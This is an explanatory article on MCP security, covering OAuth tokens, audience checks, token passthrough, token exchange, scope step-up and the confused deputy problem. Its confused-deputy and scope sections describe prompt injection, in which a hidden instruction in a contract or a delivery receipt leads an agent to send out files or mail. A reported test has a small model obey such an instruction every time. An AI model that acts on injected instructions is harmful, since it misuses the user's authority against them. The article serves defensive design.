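# MCP server security: token passthrough, OAuth scopes, server-side request forgery and confused deputies

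## How an AI agent gets permission to use an MCP server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications use tools and data held by other programs. A large language model produces only text, so the application around it has to call another program to read a calendar, query a database or rename a file. MCP gives these calls a common format, so an application can use many services without separate code for each. Anthropic published the protocol in November 2024, and its use has grown quickly. The project's announcement of its latest version, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported that the main software libraries for building MCP programs were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month.

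An application is usually called an AI agent when the model chooses which tools to call and in what order. The tools act for a person, so a tool that reads mail needs authority to access that person's mailbox. MCP security is largely about who granted that authority, which program holds it and for what purpose. Attackers target the points where authority passes from one program to another, so understanding the attacks requires knowing how authority is normally granted.

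### Hosts, clients and servers

Suppose Ana's company keeps its contracts with an online storage provider, and she asks the desktop assistant on her laptop to find the current supplier contract and summarise its termination clause. The assistant cannot reach the storage provider directly, but it can connect to a document MCP server, a program that offers tools such as "search documents" and "read document". That server fetches the file by calling the storage provider's programming interface, the third-party API. At least three programs take part, possibly run by three different organisations, but only Ana has the right to read the contract.

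Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) names the parts. The host is the application that Ana sees, here the assistant. The host runs one or more MCP clients, each connected to exactly one MCP server, so an assistant that also used a calendar server would run a second client for it. The MCP server offers tools, data and ready-made prompts. A tool call is a short structured message containing the tool's name and arguments; the example in the July 2026 announcement calls a tool named "search" with the query "otters".

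The host is responsible for most of the security in this design. It decides which connections to allow, asks the user for consent and keeps the full conversation. Each server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to see into the other servers. But the host also combines the results from all its clients for the model to read, so text from a careless or hostile server can end up beside text from a trustworthy one.

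### Local and remote servers

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes two standard transports, or ways for the client and server to exchange messages. With stdio, the client launches the server as a subprocess on the same machine, and they exchange messages line by line through the standard input and output that operating systems give every program. With Streamable HTTP, the server sits at a web address and the client sends it each message as an ordinary web request.

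The two cases need different kinds of permission. A local stdio server takes its credentials from its environment, typically a key that the user or a configuration file has put in a variable before the program starts. Nobody logs in and no consent page appears. The subprocess also normally runs under the user's own operating-system account. If Ana ran her document server locally, it could usually open any file that she can, so she would mainly be deciding whether to trust it when she installed it.

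A remote MCP server runs on somebody else's computer and has many callers, so it has to establish which person a request comes from and what that person has allowed the calling program to do. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that promotes open standards for agents, MCP was originally designed for a single application talking to a local process, which did not raise this problem.

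The current revision of the specification is dated 28 July 2026. In it, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* follows the usual convention of internet standards, in which "must" marks a requirement, "should" a strong recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, and "may" a free choice. Authorization is optional. Remote servers that use HTTP should follow the document's rules, while local servers that use stdio should not, and should get credentials from the environment instead. The June 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), had the same wording. A remote server that accepts anonymous requests from the whole internet can therefore conform to the protocol, and every "must" in the procedure below applies only to implementers who support authorization.

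### The vocabulary of OAuth

For remote servers, MCP relies on OAuth, the standard behind web pages that ask whether an app may see your calendar. OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to an account at another service without sharing a password. MCP uses a subset of OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, along with several companion standards.

OAuth has four roles. Ana is the resource owner, since the documents are hers to share. The MCP client in her assistant is the OAuth client. The document MCP server is the resource server, which holds the documents and checks credentials before releasing them. The authorization server logs Ana in, asks for her consent and issues the credentials. It may be part of the same service as the MCP server or a separate one, such as the login system her employer uses for everything. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy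 of MCP Authorization*, compares the authorization server to a passport office and the MCP server to the bouncer who inspects the passport, and traces many errors in reasoning about MCP to confusing the two.

The main credential is the access token, a string that lets its holder make requests on a user's behalf for a limited time. MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy, including a thief. When an access token expires, the client can exchange a longer-lasting refresh token for a new access token at the authorization server, so Ana doesn't have to log in again. Each access token should be issued for one service, called its audience, and no other service should accept it. The token also carries scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`. Ana gives consent by approving a particular client and set of scopes on a page that the authorization server displays.

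After Ana consents, the authorization server sends her browser to a redirect address that the client has declared in advance. It attaches an authorization code, a short-lived string that the client exchanges for the token. The client can also send a random value called `state` at the start and check that the same value comes back, to detect responses to requests it never made.

PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) protects the code itself. The client invents a random secret, the verifier, and at first sends only a fingerprint of it, the challenge:

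challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))

SHA-256 is a one-way function, so nobody can work back from the challenge to the verifier. The client reveals the verifier only when it redeems the code. The authorization server then computes the verifier's SHA-256 hash and checks that it matches the challenge. Someone who intercepts the code but lacks the verifier cannot use it. This matters most for programs like Ana's assistant, which OAuth calls public clients, because a secret built into software on thousands of laptops would not stay secret.

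### From the first refusal to the first tool call

Ana's assistant has never contacted the document server before, so its client has no token and sends the request without one. The server replies with HTTP status 401, "Unauthorized", and a header that gives the address of a metadata file and, usually, the scope that the operation needs, here `files:read`. The client normally goes on to request that scope. If the header doesn't give the file's address, the client looks for the file at standard locations under the server's own web address.

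The metadata file describes the MCP server and must name at least one authorization server. This creates the first binding, between the document server and the login services whose tokens it accepts. Neither Ana nor her assistant needs to know in advance where she should log in. If the file lists several authorization servers, the client picks one and must keep its credentials and tokens for each of them separate. The weakness is that the MCP server supplies this information itself, so the information is only as trustworthy as the server.

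Next the client fetches a second metadata file from the authorization server. It contains the login and token addresses, the optional features the server supports, and an issuer, the web address that identifies the authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires this issuer to be identical to the one the client used to work out where to find the file. The client must therefore discard a file fetched from attacker.example that gives honest.example as its issuer. The check ties the login and token addresses to one issuer, which the client records for later. The client must also stop if the file does not state that the authorization server supports PKCE.

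The client now needs an identifier of its own, a client ID. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) allows three methods and recommends an order for trying them:

1. Pre-registration: the maker of the assistant, or Ana herself, has already registered it with this authorization server and has an ID ready.
2. A client ID metadata document: the maker publishes a small file at an https address, and that address is the ID.
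3. Dynamic client registration: the client sends its details to the authorization server, which returns a fresh ID. The July 2026 revision deprecates this method and keeps it only for older authorization servers.

If all three fail, the application asks the user to type in an ID. Any assistant may connect to any server, and according to the Model Context Protocol blog, nobody can register every client with every authorization server. Dynamic registration, the third method, avoids this problem, but Dissanayaka points out that the authorization server must then store a record for every short-lived client. The second method, a metadata document, is preferred because the authorization server only has to fetch a file when the client appears.

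The methods also differ in what they tie a client ID to. A metadata document ties the ID to a display name and a list of redirect addresses, and the authorization server must check that the ID in the file exactly matches the address the file came from. Any authorization server can fetch the file, so the same ID works everywhere. IDs from the other two methods belong to the authorization server that issued them. The client stores them under that server's issuer and must never present them to another server. None of this proves that the program on Ana's laptop is the genuine assistant, since anyone can copy a public ID, which leads to the abuses of registration.

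The client generates a PKCE verifier, stores it with the recorded issuer, and opens Ana's browser at the authorization server's login page. The URL includes the client ID, the redirect address, the scope `files:read`, the PKCE challenge and a `resource` parameter containing the URL of the document MCP server. After Ana logs in, the authorization server checks that the redirect address exactly matches one the client has registered. It then shows her a consent page with the client's name and the host her browser will return to. For a desktop program, that host is usually her own machine, with an address like `http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback`. The specification recommends an extra warning in this case, because a metadata document cannot show which program on the laptop is listening. Ana's approval covers her own account, one client and one set of scopes.

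The browser then returns the authorization code to the client. The client compares the issuer named in the response with the one it recorded, to guard against a swap of authorization servers, and checks `state` if it sent one. It then sends the code, the PKCE verifier and, again, the `resource` parameter directly to the authorization server, outside the browser. The PKCE challenge binds the code to the client that started the process, so only that client can exchange it. The authorization server returns an access token and may also return a refresh token.

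The access token should now work only at the document server. However, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* says that `resource` binds a token to its audience only if the authorization server supports the parameter, and that clients must send it regardless. The MCP server must also confirm that each token was meant for it. If the authorization server leaves out the audience and the MCP server skips this check, a token for one service will also work at another, and neither Ana nor her assistant would notice.

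Under the rules on the same page, authorization servers should issue short-lived access tokens to limit the damage if tokens are stolen. They must also rotate refresh tokens for public clients, replacing each one when it is used.

The client then repeats its original request with the token in a header. It must also attach the token to every later request and never put it in a web address, where logs and browser histories would record it. For each call, the document server checks that the token is valid, names the right audience and has scopes that cover the operation. If the token is invalid or expired, the server returns another 401. If Ana later asks the assistant to rename the file, the server can return a 403 that names the missing scope, and the client can ask her to grant it.

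The storage provider holds the contract. To fetch it, the document server acts as an OAuth client and uses a separate token issued by the storage provider's authorization server. It must not forward the token it received from Ana's assistant. The two grants have different audiences, since one lets the assistant use the document server and the other lets the document server use the storage API.

Dissanayaka points out that OAuth records consent once, when the user grants access, but the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. The token proves that Ana let the assistant read files, but not that she wants this file read today for this reason.

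### Five revisions in under two years

Servers in use today follow different versions of these rules. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, describes the changes and warns that servers from the protocol's first year probably rely on assumptions the specification has since dropped. The table draws on that account, the Model Context Protocol project's change logs from November 2025 and, for the latest revision, the project's *Key Changes* (2026).

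| Revision | Main changes for authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization framework; implementers chose their own method or none |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | MCP servers become OAuth resource servers, with metadata that points to their authorization servers; clients must name the intended audience of a token |
| November 2025 | Client ID metadata documents; consent to further scopes in increments; a second format for authorization server metadata, from the login standard OpenID Connect |
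| July 2026 | A stateless protocol; a client check on the issuer; client credentials tied to their issuer; deprecation of dynamic client registration |

"Stateless" in the last row means that the protocol no longer has sessions. Earlier versions opened a connection with a handshake and then recognised later messages by a session identifier. Since July 2026 every request is independent and carries its own protocol version and capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it. A server that needs to remember something between calls now gives the model a handle, a reference that the model passes back as an ordinary tool argument. The project made the change for reliability and scale, but it also affects security. A handle shows which piece of work a request belongs to, and the server must still use the token to determine who is making the request.

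Dynamic client registration will stay in the specification until at least July 2027, because the project promises at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. Clients must verify the issuer when the response includes one, but the specification only recommends that authorization servers include it. The project expects to require servers to do so in a later revision.

### The confused deputy

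All these bindings are meant to prevent one party's authority from being used for another party's purposes. In computer security, this failure is called the confused deputy problem. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells what he called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, from a system directory named SYSX. A customer could give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. The compiler also gathered statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX, so the operators had given it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were in SYSX too. One customer learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the file for debugging output.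 The customer had no right to write to that file, but the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to write there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to files in that directory, which did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code. A special rule for the billing file would leave every other sensitive file exposed. The output code was correct when written and became wrong when someone gave the compiler an extra licence for an unrelated purpose. Tymshare added a way for a program to state which of its two authorities it was using, then found that some programs needed more than two.

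Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources", the customer and its own licence, and having no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority for a party who lacks that authority. In Hardy's case, the compiler broke no access rule, and every permission check worked as its designers intended.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) explain in *Capability Myths Demolished* why such programs are so easy to trick. They define ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". For example, when a program on a Unix system opens a file, it gives the file name, and the system permits the request if any of the program's permissions allow it. They compare this to a world where doors have no keys and open for anyone who is allowed through. A program in that world cannot use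 one permission for the statistics and another for the customer's output, because it never chooses which permission to use. With keys, the compiler would use its own key for the statistics file and the customer's key for the customer's output, so a customer without a key to the billing file could not use the compiler to damage that file.

Miller and colleagues note that a program with keys is as easy to confuse as before if it tries every key until one fits. They also identify a second cause of confusion, which is that the name of a thing and the right to use it often reach a program by different routes, so one party picks the target and another supplies the permission. Hardy's remedy, the capability, is a single unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use.

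OAuth, as MCP uses it, only partly prevents the confused deputy problem. An access token is something like a labeled key, since the client selects it for a given server, and its audience and scopes limit where and how it can be used. But a token for `files:read` does not identify a particular file. Ana's request supplies the document's name separately, as the Tymshare customer did with the output file. If the document server uses one powerful account to reach the storage API for all its users, it has the same weakness as the Tymshare compiler unless it checks that the caller is allowed to access the named document.

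Unlike Hardy's compiler, the agent relies on a language model to choose the tool and the arguments. The client then attaches whatever token that server requires, so Ana's authority is in effect ambient for anyone who can influence the model's choice. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because they have no internal boundary between instructions and data. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it. If a supplier hides a sentence in the contract that tells the reader's assistant to fetch and send out other files, the model may comply. This is called prompt injection. The resulting requests would carry a genuine token with the right audience and scope, so the document server would have no grounds in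 OAuth for refusing them.

David C argues that ordinary confused deputies can be repaired but a confused model probably cannot, so designers should limit what it can do. He favours fixed rules outside the model, and cites one from an online exchange between two developers, which says that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. Under that rule, Ana's assistant would lose access to her other files while it read the supplier's contract. This would be safer, but the assistant could no longer compare the contract with last year's.

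## Token passthrough: accepting and forwarding tokens meant for another service

Ana's request for the supplier contract should involve two access tokens, one that her assistant presents to the document server and another that the document server presents to the storage API. In some products, the assistant instead obtains a single token for the storage API and hands it to the document server, which copies it into its own request. The server then needs almost no OAuth code, and the storage provider can still attribute the request to Ana.

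The Model Context Protocol's security guidance forbids token passthrough, which combines two mistakes. The MCP server accepts a token without checking that the authorization server issued it for that server, and it forwards the token unchanged to a third-party API. A server can make either mistake without the other, and the consequences differ.

### What each mistake allows

Suppose the document server skips the audience check but uses its own credential at the storage API. Ana also uses a calendar MCP server, and both servers trust her employer's login system. Whoever runs the calendar server, or has broken into it, receives a token from Ana's assistant each time she checks her calendar. That person can present the token to the document server, which accepts it because it is a genuine token for Ana, and fetches her contracts. The storage provider cannot stop this, because the request it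 receives is an ordinary one from the document server.

Suppose the document server checks the audience correctly and then forwards the token to the storage API. If the API makes the same check, it rejects the token because it was issued for the document server, and the tool fails. If the API makes no check, the tool works, but the storage provider now holds a token that is also valid at the document server. Anyone who steals it from the provider can call the document server as Ana.

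A server that both accepts and forwards tokens meant for another service can relay stolen ones. A thief who has stolen a storage token elsewhere can send it through the document server, which passes it on without checking or replacing it. The storage API may treat the token as already checked because it came from a known server. If it does, neither service checks the token, and the storage API becomes a confused deputy.

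Developers make these mistakes in published code. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026), which classifies faults from public code repositories, lists both audience mismatches and tokens that servers forward without proper verification. In one of its examples, from a project called zen-mcp-server, a mismatched claim instead made token validation fail, so the server could not handle the request. A check against the wrong value locks out legitimate users, which gives a hurried developer a reason to remove the check.

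### Four tokens at Ana's document server

Many authorization servers issue access tokens as JSON Web Tokens. Such a token holds a short list of named values, called claims, and a signature that only the authorization server can produce. The claims in the token that Ana's assistant presents might be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://docs.example.com/mcp",
  "sub": "ana-4821",
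  "scope": "files:read",
  "exp": 1796466600
}
```

The subject (`sub`) is Ana, the issuer (`iss`) is her employer's login system, and the audience (`aud`) is the document server. The expiry time (`exp`) is given in seconds since the start of 1970 and here means 10:30 UTC on 5 December 2026. The document server verifies the signature with the issuer's public key, confirms that it trusts the issuer, looks for its own address in the audience, and compares the expiry time with its clock. If these checks pass, it then checks whether the scope covers the tool.

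Four different tokens arrive at 10:00 that morning:

| Token | What the document server finds | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | Every claim matches | Accept it, and run the tool if the scope allows |
| One for the calendar server | Genuine signature, same issuer, same subject, still in date, but the audience is the calendar server | Refuse with a 401 |
| An expired one | The expiry time was 09:30 | Refuse with a 401; the client can use its refresh token to get another |
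| An opaque one | A random string with no readable claims | Look it up at the authorization server, then apply the same checks to the reply |

The calendar token passes every check except the audience check. A developer who tests a server with a valid token, an expired one and a forged one will see the right result each time and may never notice that the audience check is missing.

To check an opaque token, the document server sends it to the authorization server, which replies with the token's status and details. OAuth calls this introspection. *RFC 8707*, which defines the `resource` parameter, specifies that the reply can include the audience in a field also called `aud`. If the reply doesn't include an audience, the document server must refuse the token unless it has another way to confirm that the token was meant for it. It should never test the token by sending it to the storage API,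 because that would already be forwarding it, and success would suggest that the token was meant for the storage API.

### The harms that the specification names

The first risk in the Model Context Protocol guidance is that passthrough lets a client avoid security controls. If Ana's assistant holds a storage token, it can call the storage API directly, bypassing any rate limits, request checks or traffic monitoring in the document server. The storage provider may also base its own limits on the token's audience or other details, and these limits stop working as intended when services share tokens.

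Passthrough also makes logs misleading. The document server may be unable to read the storage provider's token, in which case it cannot tell which client is calling. The provider's log may attribute the request to the assistant, because the token was issued to it, even though the document server sent the request. After a leak, Ana's company could search the provider's records without finding the server that had handled every file.

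Token passthrough also makes stolen tokens more damaging. When several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one of them can use its tokens at the others. If a server forwards tokens without checking their claims, someone with a stolen token can also extract data through that server.

The last argument in the guidance is that a server that only relays requests today may need its own controls later, and adding them is easier if it has had its own tokens from the start.

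### One token for each service

The remedy starts with the `resource` parameter, in which Ana's assistant names the document server when it asks for a token:

`resource=https%3A%2F%2Fdocs.example.com%2Fmcp`

The value should be as specific as possible. When one host serves many customers, Campbell and colleagues recommend including any part of the address that identifies the customer, so that one customer's token is rejected at another's section. They allow a client to list several resources in one request but discourage it. The resulting token carries every requested scope at every listed service. If Ana's assistant asked for `files:read` and `calendar:write` at both of her servers, each server would receive a token that it could use at the other.

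The audience check works only if the authorization server and the document server agree on the exact value, because the standard lets an authorization server replace the address with a more general identifier.

The document server still needs its own token for the storage API, and it can get one in two ways. One way is to ask Ana for a second consent by sending her browser to the storage provider's login page, where she approves the document server as a client. She has then made two separate grants and can withdraw either one.

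This arrangement is common. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 119 remote servers that use OAuth and found that 81 also act as an OAuth client to another service. Some of these have a weakness: they require PKCE from their clients but omit it from their own requests to the third party. The second consent also needs a person at a browser, and a server that uses one client ID for all its users must take extra care over whose consent it relies on.

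The other way is token exchange, in which the document server trades the token it received for a new one. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define the request. It works only if the storage API trusts the authorization server that issues the new token. Suppose Ana's company has arranged for the storage provider to accept tokens from the company's login system. The document server would send that system the following request, shown here without the usual web encoding:

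```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example.com
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded
Authorization: Basic DOCUMENT_SERVER_ID_AND_SECRET

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&resource=https://storage.example.net/api
&scope=files:read
&subject_token=TOKEN_FROM_ANAS_ASSISTANT
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=TOKEN_IDENTIFYING_THE_DOCUMENT_SERVER
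&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
```

The subject token identifies the person for whom the server is asking, and the actor token identifies the program that will do the work. The login system validates both, applies its policy and returns a token with new claims:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://storage.example.net/api",
  "sub": "ana-4821",
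  "scope": "files:read",
  "exp": 1796464860,
  "act": { "sub": "https://docs.example.com/mcp" }
}
```

The subject is still Ana, but the audience is now the storage API, and the `act` claim records that the document server is acting for her. Jones and colleagues call this delegation. If the document server leaves out the actor token, this becomes impersonation, and the storage provider cannot distinguish the server from Ana. The provider's log would have the same gap that passthrough leaves.

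Longer chains nest one `act` claim inside another. If the document server passed the work to an indexing service that made its own exchange, the outer `act` would name the indexing service and the inner one the document server. The storage API must base its decision only on the current actor and the token's top-level claims, because earlier actors are listed only for information.

If the authorization server exchanges tokens without checking who is asking, a thief can trade one stolen token for others. Requiring the document server's ID and secret guards against this. The authorization server can also put a `may_act` claim in Ana's original token to name the one program allowed to act for her.

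Cancelling the old token does not automatically cancel the new one, so the new one should expire quickly. The token in the example above lasts one minute, as does the one in the standard's main example.

Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026), in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*, report using token exchange in a company system that sits in front of dozens of MCP servers. An agent exchanges the user's token for one that names both the user and the agent. They found that the most common configuration error was checking the incoming token for the new token's audience. In Ana's case, the login system must check that the token it receives has the document server as its audience, and must name the storage API as the audience of the token it issues. Kumar and colleagues found the organisational work harder than the cryptography, partly because their identity team had never needed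 to enable token exchange before.

MCP's core authorization rules require a separate token but let implementers choose how to get it. According to tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), there is an open request on the MCP repository to explicitly support token exchanges on a user's behalf, because every enterprise currently improvises this step. Deployments also rely on private conventions for what the `client_id`, `sub` and `act.sub` fields in a token mean. A draft standard, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, aims to define each field.

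### The case against the ban

The blogger peteski22 (2025), in *MCP's Identity Crisis*, argues that the ban misunderstands how companies handle identity. He writes that commercial API gateways routinely check a token's issuer, audience and expiry before forwarding it, which he calls "validated passthrough". He thinks these checks provide the security, so forwarding adds no danger. He also points out that scheduled jobs have no browser for a second consent step, that many company networks block outside login pages, and that the ban makes every server author build an OAuth client.

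His evidence is that the official servers for Grafana, GitHub and Stripe all take a fixed key when they start, which ties each running copy to one identity. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because in his examples the client launches the server locally, where the specification calls for a credential from the environment. But his complaint about remote servers still applies, because they need a way to identify the user to the third-party API.

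He also asks why anyone would trust an MCP server with a user's data but not with a token. The ban still allows the document server to hold a storage token, which it gets after a second consent or an exchange. The storage provider's authorization server, or one it trusts, issues that token to the document server. The token carries the server's own identity and scopes, and Ana's company can cancel it without disconnecting her assistant. A forwarded token has none of these properties. In his example code, the expected audience is the third-party API, so the MCP server accepts a credential that was never meant for it.

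The critics have a stronger argument about what developers do instead. Gurnani's *Multi-User MCP in Production* describes teams that give the server one shared account for each outside service. Comments then appear under the wrong name, and users see records that their own accounts could not open. A shared account avoids passthrough, but the server, like Hardy's compiler, then uses its own authority on behalf of users. For Ana's colleagues, forwarding a checked token would be safer than using a shared account without checking who is asking.

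### When one company runs both services

The ban is hardest to defend when the same company owns the MCP server and the API behind it. Apollo's *Limitations*, the documentation for a server that connects agents to GraphQL APIs, states that the server forwards client tokens. Its customers' APIs often read the original token to identify the user and keep each tenant's data separate. Apollo acknowledges the confused deputy risk and advises using the server only with APIs that accept the same tokens and audiences. It plans to move to token exchange or a separate login.

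One compromise is a token whose audience names both the MCP server and the API behind it. Glama's *ADR-005*, a design record for an MCP server that connects to the file-sharing system Nextcloud, makes this the default. The MCP server and Nextcloud each check that the audience includes their own name. *ADR-005* describes this as compliant, and it does stop the server from accepting tokens meant only for another service. But the server still forwards the client's token to the API, which the specification prohibits, with no exception for tokens with two audiences.

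Separate tokens would help more if an attacker breaks into the API than if the attacker breaks into the MCP server. A token with two audiences taken from the API also works at the MCP server, while an exchanged token does not. An attacker who controls the MCP server can use its credentials to make exchanges, but each exchange would still pass through the authorization server, which can log it, narrow its scope or refuse it. The company could also stop all of these exchanges by disabling a single client.

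This benefit is modest, but token exchange is also easiest to set up when one company runs both services. They already trust the same authorization server, so exchange needs no agreement with another company and no second consent page. A general exemption for such services would also be hard to apply, because a client can't reliably tell whether an MCP server and the API behind it have the same owner. If the company can build the MCP endpoint into the API itself, there is only one service and one audience, so neither passthrough nor exchange is needed.

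### When the authorization server ignores the resource parameter

*RFC 8707* recommends, but does not require, that an authorization server act on the `resource` parameter. A server that ignores it may issue a token with no audience or the wrong one. The glossary of Zuplo, an API management company, describes login systems that issue tokens whose audience is the login system itself or the API behind the MCP server.

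In that case the parameter gives no protection, and security depends on the MCP server. A strict document server refuses the token, so Ana logs in successfully and then sees every call fail. A lax one appears to work, but it accepts this token and any other from the same login system. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software and so has a commercial interest in the issue, reported in September that implementers still widely omit both the parameter and the audience check, although the specification has required both since June 2025.

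The proper fix is to have the authorization server issue tokens with a fixed audience for the service, which an administrator can often configure. Another option is to use an authorization server that issues tokens only for the document server. A valid signature from that issuer would then show that the token was meant for the document server, which arguably satisfies the specification's allowance for other ways of verifying the recipient.

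The client can do little, since it is not supposed to depend on the contents of an access token. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2026) proposes that the authorization server return the `resource` value with the token. Ana's assistant could then compare that value with the resource it requested and, if they differ, stop before sending the token. The March 2026 draft was due to expire that September unless McGuinness and Hanson renewed it.

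### Static API keys

Many MCP servers use no OAuth tokens, so these questions don't arise. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote servers, of which 2,312 (29 percent) relied on static tokens or API keys. Such a key is usually a fixed string with no readable audience, subject or expiry, so the document server can't check the audience against its own address and can only look the key up in a list.

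If the document server issues a separate key to each user and accepts no others, checking keys against its list of issued keys serves the same purpose as an audience check. However, each key stays valid until someone revokes it and often carries broad permissions. Careless key management removes even the protection of the list. *Exposed by Design* (2026) examined 414 servers reachable from the internet and found that 380 lacked OAuth. Among the static-token servers it reported as vulnerable, the tokens were frequently predictable or empty, which gives no more protection than leaving the server open.

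Whether using a third-party API key amounts to token passthrough depends on where the server gets the key. If the document server's operator keeps a storage key on the server, the client sends no key to forward, but the server has the same problem as with a shared account. If Ana pastes her own storage key into the assistant and the assistant sends it to a remote document server, the server accepts and forwards a credential that the storage provider issued for its own API. This is in substance token passthrough, and the key may never expire.

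Software can allow token passthrough without having a feature by that name. A reply on Apollo's forum, *Any roadmap to support authorization headers soon?*, distinguishes token passthrough from general forwarding of request headers, but acknowledges that users could put API keys or tokens in the forwarded headers. It considers blocking sensitive headers by default, with an option to override the block.

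## Which OAuth scopes a client asks for

A token's scopes determine what its holder can do on the server named as its audience. Someone who steals Ana's token for the document server gets every permission in it, so the damage depends on which scopes her assistant requested. The assistant has to request them before it knows what Ana will want, and often for a service its makers have never heard of.

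### The first request

Model Context Protocol recommends that clients choose their first scopes in this order:

1. If the server's 401 reply names scopes, request those.
2. If it names none, request every scope in `scopes_supported`, a list in the MCP server's metadata file.
3. If the file has no such list, leave out the `scope` parameter.

In the third case, OAuth leaves the choice to the authorization server, which either applies a default or rejects the request.

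Servers should name scopes in the 401 reply but don't have to. Clients must treat the named scopes as what the current operation needs, and must not assume that they match the published list. The document server could require `contracts:read` for the legal department's folder without including that scope in its published list.

The second step is fairly safe if the list is short. Under the specification, `scopes_supported` is meant to list only the minimum scopes needed for basic functions, but the field's name suggests a complete list. If an operator lists every scope the server understands, any client whose 401 response doesn't specify scopes will request all of them when it first connects.

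### Step-up authorization

Clients obtain further scopes through step-up authorization. When Ana's assistant tries to rename a file with a read-only token, the document server should refuse with a 403. The reply's header should contain the error code `insufficient_scope`, the scopes the operation needs (here `files:write`), and the address of the server's metadata file.

The client adds `files:write` to the scopes it requested before, sends Ana's browser back to the authorization server and repeats the call with the new token. It should keep track of which upgrades it has tried and retry only a few times before treating the failure as permanent, because a misconfigured server could otherwise send Ana to the consent page indefinitely. The server should list all the missing scopes in one reply so that Ana doesn't have to go back several times for a single operation.

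Suppose the document server has four scopes: `files:read`, `files:write`, `files:delete` and `files:admin`, which allows changing who can open a file. In one morning, Ana asks her assistant to read the supplier contract, rename it and delete an old draft. The table compares what a thief could do with her newest token after each operation. The right-hand column shows the case where the 401 reply names no scopes and `scopes_supported` lists all four.

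| Token stolen after | Server names scopes precisely | Server names none |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the contract | Read Ana's files | Read, change and delete her files, and open them to other people |
| Renaming it | Read and change her files | The same |
| Deleting the draft | Read, change and delete her files | The same |

Precise scopes help most at the start, and for people who only read. By the end of the morning, the two tokens differ by one scope, and Ana has seen three consent pages instead of one. But a thief can't normally upgrade a stolen token, because Ana has to log in and approve the step-up.

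A later draft of the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists other problems with broad tokens. Revoking one interrupts everything the user does with the server, and if the log shows the same all-purpose scope for every call, it is hard to tell what the user intended.

Some clients handle step-up badly. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a post on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, reports that the client displayed the error but offered no way to approve the extra scope during the session. The user apparently had to log out and consent again. Operators whose customers use such clients have a reason to require every scope at the start.

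### How permissions accumulate

Clients did not always keep their existing scopes when they requested new ones. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a test of the example client from MCP's official TypeScript library, using a server that required a different scope for each tool. The client held `employees:read` and called a tool that needed `employees:write`. It requested only the new scope, so its next token could write but no longer read. When a later call needed to read, the client requested only that scope and lost write access. The browser kept reopening as the client switched between the two.

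The revision then in force, Model Context Protocol (2025), told clients to treat the scopes in a server's reply as "authoritative for satisfying the current request". That left it unclear whether those scopes were an addition or the complete set. According to Soormally, the revision also encouraged servers to repeat the scopes a client already had. He objected that this required servers to keep track of each client's permissions and departed from the OAuth standard for bearer tokens, in which the field describes only what the requested resource needs. He proposed that servers name the scopes for the operation and clients do the adding. The July 2026 revision adopts this division of work:

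next request = scopes requested before ∪ scopes named in the 403 reply

The step-up procedure never removes a scope. After Ana's assistant deletes the draft, it keeps `files:delete` while it reads contracts for the rest of the week. OAuth lets a client ask for fewer scopes when it renews a token, but the MCP procedure doesn't include this step.

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the excess by counting the permissions that are available but not needed at each step of a task, then adding up the counts. Ana's morning has three steps, each needing one scope. A token with all four scopes has three spare ones at every step, for a total of 9. A token granted only the three scopes she will use, all at the start, scores 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Under the union rule the score is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, and it is 0 if each permission expires after its step.

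Yu and colleagues applied the measure to 12 simulated workflows. The average was 26 when the agent received all the permissions for its task at the start and 13 when it received them as needed and kept them, as under the union rule. Keeping permissions after their last use accounted for 13 in both cases, so requesting them as needed removed only the excess that came from granting them early.

A small model, Qwen2 7B, also handled simulated mail. After it had sent an approved message, it received a delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another to an outside address. The model tried to do so every time. The message went out in all nine runs where the sending permission persisted and in none of the three where it had expired. The test shows how a leftover permission can be misused but not how often this matters, because it used one workflow and the expiring policy was set up in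 advance with the permission each step needed, which a real server would have to work out.

### If Ana refuses a scope

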